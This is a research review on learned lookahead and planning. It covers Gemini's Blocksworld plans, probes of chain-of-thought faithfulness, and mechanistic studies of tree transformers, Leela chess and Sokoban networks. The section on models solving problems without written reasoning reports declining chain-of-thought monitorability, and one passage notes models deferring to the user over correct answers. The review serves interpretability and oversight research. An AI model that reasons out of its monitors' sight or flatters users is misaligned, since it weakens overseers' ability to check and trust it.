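$$C_{\mathrm{opt}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2\,\mathrm{depth}(b) + 2(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

Every covering block takes two steps to move to the table, and every target except the lowest takes two steps to put in place. In the example, this gives $14 + 6 + 2 = 22$ steps.

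The researchers made four sets of problems. High Towers has 12 towers and one target, with towers up to 993 blocks high. Harvest has up to 207 short towers with a target in each. Interleaved Harvest puts two targets in each tower and makes the solver alternate between towers. The Grand Challenge increases the height, the number of towers and the number of targets together.

Gemini 3 Pro received the PDDL files and one solved example, and could reason before answering. The researchers compared it with LAMA, which accepts any valid plan, and with a version of A* that guarantees the shortest plan. Both planners had 60 seconds per problem. A* solved only the smallest High Towers problem. The table gives the results for the other two:

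| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans, Gemini | Of these, shortest possible | Valid plans, LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini solved more problems than LAMA in every set, including one that needed 619 steps. But LAMA's results depend on the time limit. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, it had 30 minutes per problem and solved 28 of 45 large Blocksworld problems, compared with 35 for Gemini 3 Pro. LAMA's search also doesn't use the fact that the towers can be cleared separately. These problems are hard for general search, but a short program based on the formula could use their structure to solve every problem in the three sets the formula covers.

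### How often the plans are optimal

Bohnet and colleagues write that Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision" and fails outright instead of writing longer plans. This is true of High Towers and the Grand Challenge, but in Harvest five of the 14 valid plans are longer than necessary, including one that takes 456 steps when 268 would do. Over all four sets, Gemini produced a valid plan for 35% of the problems, and 70% of those plans were as short as possible. The paper also gives a success rate of about 58% for each Harvest set, but its detailed results imply 33% for the standard set and 36% for the interleaved one.

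In High Towers, finding an optimal plan takes little skill once the solver has found the right tower. The only way to reach the target is to remove the blocks above it, so any plan that leaves the other towers alone is the shortest. Requiring an optimal plan rules out putting every block on the table, but the solver still doesn't have to compare alternative plans.

Interleaved Harvest is more demanding because the order of moves affects the length of the plan. The shortest plan stacks some targets directly on the new tower instead of putting them on the table first. With 12 towers, Gemini took 182 steps when 152 were enough, and unnecessary stops on the table would account for up to 24 of the 30 extra steps. The paper describes LAMA's plans as consistently less efficient here, but with eight and ten towers LAMA found the shortest plan and Gemini did not. Gemini's plans were optimal for the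 three smallest problems, but also for those with 28 and 72 towers.

The researchers interpret the abrupt failures on larger problems as a limit on working memory or on the simulation itself, but occasional mistakes could produce the same pattern. If a model makes a mistake in 0.14% of its steps, about half of its 500-step plans will be invalid. The researchers also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs and renamed the actions. Of the 19 invalid plans for the Grand Challenge in this form, 12 have the optimal number of steps, which suggests that at least some went wrong in only a few places.

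### Simulation or geometry

For successful plans, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, regardless of the problem set. The published summaries of its reasoning fit this pattern. The summary in the example shows Gemini first noting that b34 is on b3, then listing all seven blocks to remove, doing the same for b16, and checking the plan before writing it. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a serial procedure in its written reasoning and uses the text as working memory.

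There is good evidence for a step-by-step procedure, but the evidence doesn't show how much the model keeps track of. The model might simulate the plan, updating which blocks are clear or in the hand after every action, or it might list the blocks above each target and turn the list into actions. Both would use a roughly constant number of tokens per step, and Bohnet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model is repeating a pattern. The model is less likely to be comparing many alternative plans, because the number of tokens needed would normally grow much faster than the length of the plan.

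They also connect the steady growth to the serial scaling hypothesis, a theoretical result that parallel computation cannot shortcut certain sequential problems. It is unclear whether this applies to tracing a tower, because the six-layer network that merged paths doubled the distance it covered at each layer. A network can therefore learn a parallel shortcut for following a chain of facts.

Bohnet and colleagues also hypothesize that Gemini represents the towers geometrically, with the blocks of one tower close together in its internal activity. They propose this because the model finds the right facts in a shuffled list, apparently without scanning the whole list. But attention compares one position with all earlier positions at once, so the model can find the block on top of b34 without writing out a scan. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometric memory only for graphs stored in a network's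 weights, whereas Gemini's towers are new in each prompt. Bohnet and colleagues had no access to Gemini's internal activity, and they leave the hypothesis open.

### Whether the written reasoning determines the answer

A model might settle on an action internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found signs of this in decisions about whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could predict the decision with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, so the early signal did not control many of the decisions. When the decision did change, the written reasoning often justified the new one.

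*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that chooses between actions. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe did barely better than one that saw only the text, scoring 0.64 to 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the end, it scored 0.976. The reasoning may have produced the decision, but the probe could also have picked up a conclusion the model had just written.

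Task difficulty explains much of the variation between such results. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. At different points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. On easier questions, which mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, long before the second model could identify an answer in the text. On graduate-level science questions, the first two methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

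Much of the written reasoning comes after the model has settled on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) puts this share at 32% to 67% on harder tests. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe a point, often a single step, at which the model's changing guesses settle into an answer that later steps don't change. But even if the text after that point is redundant, the earlier text may still have determined the answer.

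Changing the written reasoning tests more directly whether a model relies on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models given altered reasoning ignored the errors and answered correctly on easy questions, but on hard questions they followed the reasoning even when it was wrong. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the type of alteration for 0.8%. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models solving multi-step arithmetic compute the answer as they write.

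Early signals of a model's answer also need careful interpretation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that its probes detect general properties that influence the answer, such as plausibility, rather than a stored decision. In that study, steering had little effect on a reasoning model's answers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the final answer from the option a model is about to mention, since a probe could pick up either one. Before the written explanation began, its probe predicted the final answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a plan of the coming reasoning in models' internal activity and found that it mostly extended only a short way ahead.

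Most of these experiments involve choosing from a few options. A plan with hundreds of steps is much harder to settle in advance, and the findings on difficulty suggest that written reasoning should matter more there. But in the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues checked every written search step and found that their models often gave a correct path after an invalid search. They also trained models on mazes paired with search records from other mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on the right records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The written comparison of cells therefore did not select the path, although it looks like deliberation.

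This finding may not extend to Gemini's Blocksworld plans. Training on irrelevant records encourages a model to ignore their content, whereas training that rewards only correct answers allows it to write whatever helps. There is also evidence that written plans can influence actions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software problems. A standard plan improved the results, and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The researchers supplied these plans, so the agents might follow their own plans less closely. A comparable test for Gemini would be to change one block in its written list and check whether the final plan changes too.

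### How much models now solve without writing

If models need written reasoning only for problems they find hard, they should need it for fewer problems as they improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a trend in this direction. The institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

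These times don't convert into a number of planning steps. A student may need 40 minutes to find an idea that the model recalls at once, and solving a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily involve choosing between actions. But the increase means that results from 2024 or 2025 models are a poor guide to what the newest models can do internally.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining. Models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, which is a direct measure of next-token prediction:

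$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(r_t \mid r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})\right)$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that this kind of training can fail to teach lookahead on a particular task. As models get better at the same objective across the varied text of pretraining, they also do more internal reasoning, although the OpenAI study did not measure lookahead specifically.

Some architectures also allow more sequential steps per token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. If so, counting its layers would underestimate the number of sequential steps in a forward pass. If the number of loops can also vary with the problem, the time per token is not constant, so the constant-time argument would not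 apply even to a model that answers without writing out its reasoning.

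## Learned lookahead in networks trained on trees, mazes and games

Outside researchers cannot inspect the strongest commercial models, and even an open language model does so many things that its computations are hard to separate. The clearest circuits for lookahead come from networks trained on a single task, where researchers know what a plan would look like and roughly where to find it. Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of network:

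| Network | Output | Autoregressive | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformer | A path, one node at a time | Yes | Next-token prediction on correct paths |
| Leela (chess) | One move for each position | No | Matching the results of an external search |
| Sokoban networks | One action at a time | No, recurrent | Reinforcement learning |

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. Each prompt lists the edges of a random 16-node tree, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with nothing below it. After ordinary next-token training on 150,000 trees, the network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

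One of the paper's examples branches only at the root:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The goal is 11, so the network has to write 1 rather than 7 after the 9. This is a path-star problem, except that the arms differ in length.

The network climbs the tree from the goal. Each layer has a single attention unit, called a head. In the first layer, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end, so the position of 11 in the edge list holds the whole edge 10→11. It also copies the goal to the last position in the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, the head looks up the edge that ends at 11 and copies its start, 10, to the last position. The third layer uses 10 to find its parent, 12, and the remaining three layers find 6, 0 and 15. A network with $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ edges this way,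 so this network can climb five.

If this account is right, the output of the head in layer 4 should depend only on which node lies three edges above the goal. The researchers should then be able to replace it with the output from any other tree that has 6 in that place, without affecting the prediction. They made such replacements for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

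$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{replaced}} - \text{loss}_{\text{uniform}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{original}} - \text{loss}_{\text{uniform}}}$$

Here $\text{loss}_{\text{uniform}}$ is the loss from giving every token the same probability. A score of 1 means the replacements did not raise the loss, and the score was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide.

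In the example, the climb ends at 15, three nodes short of the 1. For such cases, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, using positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, and starting before the goal appears in the prompt. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. One of them might store the climb from 15 through 13 and 5 to 1, which the last layers can then join to the first climb. When the researchers replaced the activity at the register tokens with activity from another tree, it made no difference for paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it had a significant effect on longer ones.

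On long paths, the network also uses a heuristic in its last two layers, which raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This often works because a leaf cannot lead to a distant goal. It would not help in the example, where nodes 1 and 7 both have children. But if 7 were a leaf, the network could choose correctly without tracing back from the goal. A correct answer on a long path is therefore weaker evidence of search than one on a short path.

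The five-edge limit applies to this procedure, not to six-layer networks in general. The six-layer networks that Saparov and colleagues studied merged paths at every layer and learned to search 20 steps ahead.

Next-token training may have worked here, despite failing on path-star graphs, because most of the trees have junctions below the root and the goals lie at many different depths. These features resemble the side branches and mixed arm lengths that let Frydenlund's models learn path-star. Brinkmann and colleagues also gave each node two tokens, one for the start of an edge and one for the end, which may have made the lookups easier. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

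The network represents only one path, and the task doesn't require more. A tree has only one path from the root to the goal, so the network has to find that path but never has to compare two successful ones.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines whether a single-layer transformer can learn the same kind of task by writing out the steps. The model would write the path from the goal back to the root and then reverse it, using a longer answer in place of more layers.

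### Maps of mazes

Mazes are also graphs, and *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) reports that transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters could learn to solve them. It also reports that the networks' vectors for maze cells partly reflected the cells' positions in space. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), later work found that the activations at a single token can encode the connections of the whole maze.

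Changing these maps was harder than reading them. Early attempts to edit a connection along a direction found by a probe had little success. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) explains that editing along such a direction also changed another feature. The researchers instead isolated the features for each connection with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reproduce a layer's activity instead of its computation.

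These results concern a map of the maze, which describes the present state. A planner needs something like a map, but a network with an accurate map could still choose each step by a simple rule. The maze studies therefore do not show whether the networks compare routes, and they are weaker evidence of lookahead than the tree study.

### A chess move two turns ahead

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a neural network with an external search that tries out sequences of moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Its 64 positions represent the squares of the board rather than words, and each square can use information from every other. It gives every legal move a probability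 in a single forward pass. It learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, so its training data already reflected the benefits of looking ahead.

In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. The knight move would only lose a knight if White could not follow it with the rook move.

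The researchers wanted positions like this one, where a network would probably need lookahead. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and discarded any in which a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to one of the winning player's moves. They then kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. The results therefore describe only difficult, forcing positions that Leela solves.

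For activation patching, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They then patched activity from the changed position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that move's probability.

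In the early layers, the changed square mattered most. Around layer 10, the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) became important. Patching it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square with no special role in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the last layers, the destination of the first move mattered most.

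One attention head, L12H12, helps explain the shift. It often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). The head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles, the effect was smaller.

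The researchers found other heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's destination square, so the network could not use those heads to work out what the piece would do there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

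Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move. Given the first move's destination $t_1$, it assigns each square $y$ a probability of being the third move's destination $t_3$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the activity at square $y$, the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A similar formula identifies the square the piece comes from. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a version of Leela with random weights. This difference shows that the probe's accuracy depended on Leela's training as well as its own. The choice of puzzles also raised the accuracy, since the third move is hard to predict in a position with several good continuations.

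Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and they say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for lookahead to later moves. Patching the destination square of the fifth move had an effect in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of the network's lookahead. Patching its destination square had a small effect, and a probe identified it only slightly better than a probe on a random network did.

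The attention heads that matter most in Leela vary with the type of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head stands out. Some heads also matter more when the line ends in checkmate, and others when it does not. So Leela may have several specialised forms of lookahead instead of one general procedure.

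Cruz also tested whether Leela represents alternatives. From about four million puzzles, he selected 609 in which two first moves each had a probability of at least 30% and led to different lines. Patching the square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. L12H12 seemed to carry information backward along each line separately.

This is good evidence that Leela can represent two futures at once and that both affect its choice. It is less clear whether Leela evaluates how the two lines end. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so weakening the support for B raises A's probability, whether that support comes from an evaluation or a familiar pattern. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz reports. He says he cannot determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

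### Lookahead that does not decide the move

Leela sometimes finds the winning move in an intermediate layer but then plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output layer to its activity after each earlier layer, which shows what the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same selection rules produced 23,601 solved puzzles, so forgotten ones are common.

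Lookahead seems to work in these puzzles too. Patching the third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The researchers gave the network the positions that would follow each move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the correct move higher than the one Leela had chosen. The network could therefore evaluate the resulting positions correctly when given them directly, but its choice of move did not reflect those evaluations.

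Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

The steering result supports their explanation but does not rule out another. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive moves could help even when the network has no hidden solution to recover. In the general set, the same steering solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It solved more of the forgotten puzzles, 62%, so hidden solutions probably account for part of the gain.

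A flaw in the training objective does not explain the failures. When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93% of the weight on the correct move. Safe play is probably a good rule in most of the games Leela learned from, but the network also applies it in positions where it is wrong.

### Plans in Sokoban

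Two groups studied a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 for Sokoban, the game of pushing boxes onto targets. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal activity from one step to the next. Its three layers run three times before each action, and the output of the top layer feeds back into the bottom one. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. It received no model of the game or examples of plans.

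Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction (if any) from which the player would next enter it and the direction (if any) in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

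To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activity at squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route at one other square. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, in percent, compared with adding directions from random probes:

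| Layer changed | Player's route | Random | Box's route | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The intervention specified only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. In the examples shown, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour. An edit that only triggered a different next action would not explain these results.

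Those levels were simple and handmade, whereas Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used difficult standard ones in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the activity so that the probe predicted a different push, the box went in the new direction 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the new push would obviously have trapped the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked.

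### Extra thinking steps

Both groups also gave the network time to compute before it acted, by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring its chosen actions. Bush and colleagues did this for five steps, and the decoded plan predicted the network's later actions more accurately with each step. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, six extra steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. In levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

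The network also gains time by itself, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box even though each step reduces its reward. The decoded plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. The network seems to have learned through reinforcement learning to delay when its plan was incomplete.

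### Two routes to the same target

The 2024 study found no sign that the network held several plans at once or compared their values. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly changed this view by explaining how the network builds its plans.

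Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square. In some channels, a high number means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as storing parts of routes. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network extends routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.

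In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes are active at first, but the channels for different directions suppress each other at the box's square, so the route with slightly higher activity soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The network therefore represents alternative routes and selects one, at least in levels like this. Its choice depends more on which route connects the box to the target first than on a comparison of rewards. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in training, yet a route's activity doesn't fall as the route gets longer. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

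Taufeeque and colleagues call the activity a learned value function and describe the network as pursuing a goal through internal planning. The network's erasure of blocked routes supports this, since a predicted obstacle changes what it does. But when two routes both work, which one the network chooses depends mostly on how quickly it completes them. Whether this shows that the network consults outcomes depends on how strong the evidence must be, but the evidence is stronger than for the tree transformer, which has only one correct path to find.

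### What carries over to language models

The tree transformer is the most similar to a language model because it is autoregressive and was trained only on next-token prediction. It therefore shows that such training can produce a backward search within one forward pass. Its register tokens also suggest that a language model could benefit from filler text by storing intermediate results at the extra positions. But a network trained only on trees can use every layer to search them, and Brinkmann and colleagues caution that large language models may solve the same task differently. They also analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves upwards.

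Leela shows that a transformer can learn lookahead in a complex domain that was not designed for studying lookahead. Like an ordinary language model, it has a fixed number of layers for each output. But its training rewarded lookahead far more directly than training on ordinary text does, because the moves it imitated came from a search. Training also rewarded lookahead in the Sokoban networks, which earned the largest reward only by finishing a level. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of training reasoning models, so the Sokoban results may be more relevant to those models than to ones trained only on text.

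The benefits of extra thinking steps are harder to transfer to ordinary transformers, because the Sokoban networks pass their full internal activity from the top layer back to the bottom, while an ordinary transformer can pass back only the token it has generated. Looped transformers and the latent lookahead method of Noci and colleagues are closer comparisons.

Language models can also override correct answers, much as the chess network overrides good moves. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the correct answer could be read from an intermediate layer, but later layers replaced it when the prompt included false examples or when the model deferred to the user. A language model may therefore represent a good continuation, and that representation may even affect the probabilities, without determining what the model writes.

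Finally, researchers studying chess and Sokoban networks had an obvious place to look for information about future moves. A future rook move, for example, has a destination square, and the network has activity at that square before it chooses the first move. A language model has no activity yet at the position of a word it has not written, so any information about that word must be in the activity at earlier tokens, mixed with everything else those tokens represent.

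## Choosing a word because of a word that comes later

Researchers can often predict what a language model will write later from its activity at earlier positions. They have predicted single tokens, properties of whole answers and events in stories. It is harder to show that a model uses this information to choose the words in between.

### Reading later output from earlier activity

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much the activity at one token reveals about the tokens beyond the next one. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", and they tested whether the activity at "in" already contains "York". Linear probes on a middle layer predicted the token after next about 25% of the time. When the researchers instead copied the activity into an unrelated prompt,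 which they had optimised to bring out the information, and let the model continue, the prediction was right more than 48% of the time. A baseline based only on which tokens often follow each other was right 20% of the time.

The higher figure overstates how much information the activity at "in" contains, because the model had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York", and the linear probes did not. The test also covered only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably easier than average.

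Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response. The probes beat chance at predicting the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, the answer a model would give after explaining its reasoning, and the animal it would introduce into a story. The probes predicted length much better than the models did when asked. The researchers call this "response planning" but leave open whether the information the probes detect influences the response.

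Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals by taking pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replacing all the activity at the last token of one prompt with activity from the other. The model then wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The model could have recovered the original animal from the rest of the prompt, which was intact, but the activity that the probes had read mostly did not determine the choice. The words before the animal were not specific to it either. In one story "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, and almost any animal could have replaced the fox.

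*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined lookahead over a longer range, across the events of a story. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. GPT-6 Sol identified 23,355 important events in them and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes on the story-writing models' activity predicted the types of at least the next four events better than predictions based only on how often each type occurred overall.

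A careful reader could also guess some of this from the story so far. For example, an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in the characters' relationship likely. The researchers therefore trained similar classifiers on a separate model's embeddings of the text. The probes clearly beat these classifiers only at predicting the next event. For later events, there is no good evidence that the model's internal activity revealed more than the text did.

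They also tried steering with the probe's direction for events between characters. In the OLMo model, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, where the probes worked about as well, steering either way lowered the share and often ruined the text. A probe can therefore predict something accurately without giving researchers control over it. The OLMo result also does not show that the activity at the end of one event normally determines the next, because they steered at every token.

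### Counting in twos

Predicting a later token from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. To write 6 after 4, the network has to represent the 4 or something equivalent. A probe trained to predict the number after next can learn to add four to the current number, and will then correctly predict 8 even if the network has computed nothing about 8.

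Real reasoning tasks show similar results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps. Longer lookahead appeared only in tasks whose written reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can find, from places in the network where patching shows that the information affects later output.

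### Computed for now or for later

Information about later tokens can end up in a network's activity for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, what the network computes for the current prediction also happens to be useful later, as with the 4 in the counting example.

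It may seem odd that next-token training could produce pre-caching at all. But later positions read the activity at earlier ones through attention, so the error at a later position also depends on what the network computed earlier. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the network's weights as it uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so training follows the sum

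$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained some networks without the $j > i$ terms, a method they call myopic training. If a myopic network does much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one probably relies on pre-caching.

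They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers $x_n$ and has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p \\ x_n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The input indicates which case applies. The network can compute $\sin(10x_n)$ when it reads $x_n$, although $y_n$ never depends on it, or it can wait and compute ten sines at once. The ordinary two-layer transformer computed the sines early. With $p = 0.3$, its loss was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic transformer and 1.26 for always predicting zero. With $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never needed, its loss was still far lower than the myopic transformer's (0.096 against 1.10).

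On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model trained from scratch had a loss of 3.28, and a myopic version had 3.40. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters).

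The researchers also trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits. Padding the numbers with zeros to ten digits raised the ordinary model's score on the hardest problems to 99%, but lowered the myopic model's score from 39% to 5%. The zeros contain no new information, so the ordinary model had apparently learned to use their positions for later calculations. This may help explain why filler text sometimes improves a language model's answers.

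This distinction differs from the one between planning and not planning. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" helps the network predict "an" immediately and "accountant" one token later. It is a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definition because it lowers the loss on the article alone, so a model trained myopically could still learn it. The small gap in GPT-2 is therefore evidence against much preparation that helps only with later tokens, but not against choosing a word to fit a later one.

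### Articles, verbs and nouns

Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires causal evidence of both forward and backward planning, for a word that comes after the next token. They tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on three tasks in which a small word must agree with a later one:

| Task | Unfinished sentence | Next word | Planned word | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
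| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

In each task, one of the two small words is correct more often, so a model can get most sentences right by always choosing it. In the first task, "a" is correct in 353 of the 458 sentences. The researchers therefore measured recall separately for each word. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of sentences requiring "an" in which the model chose it.

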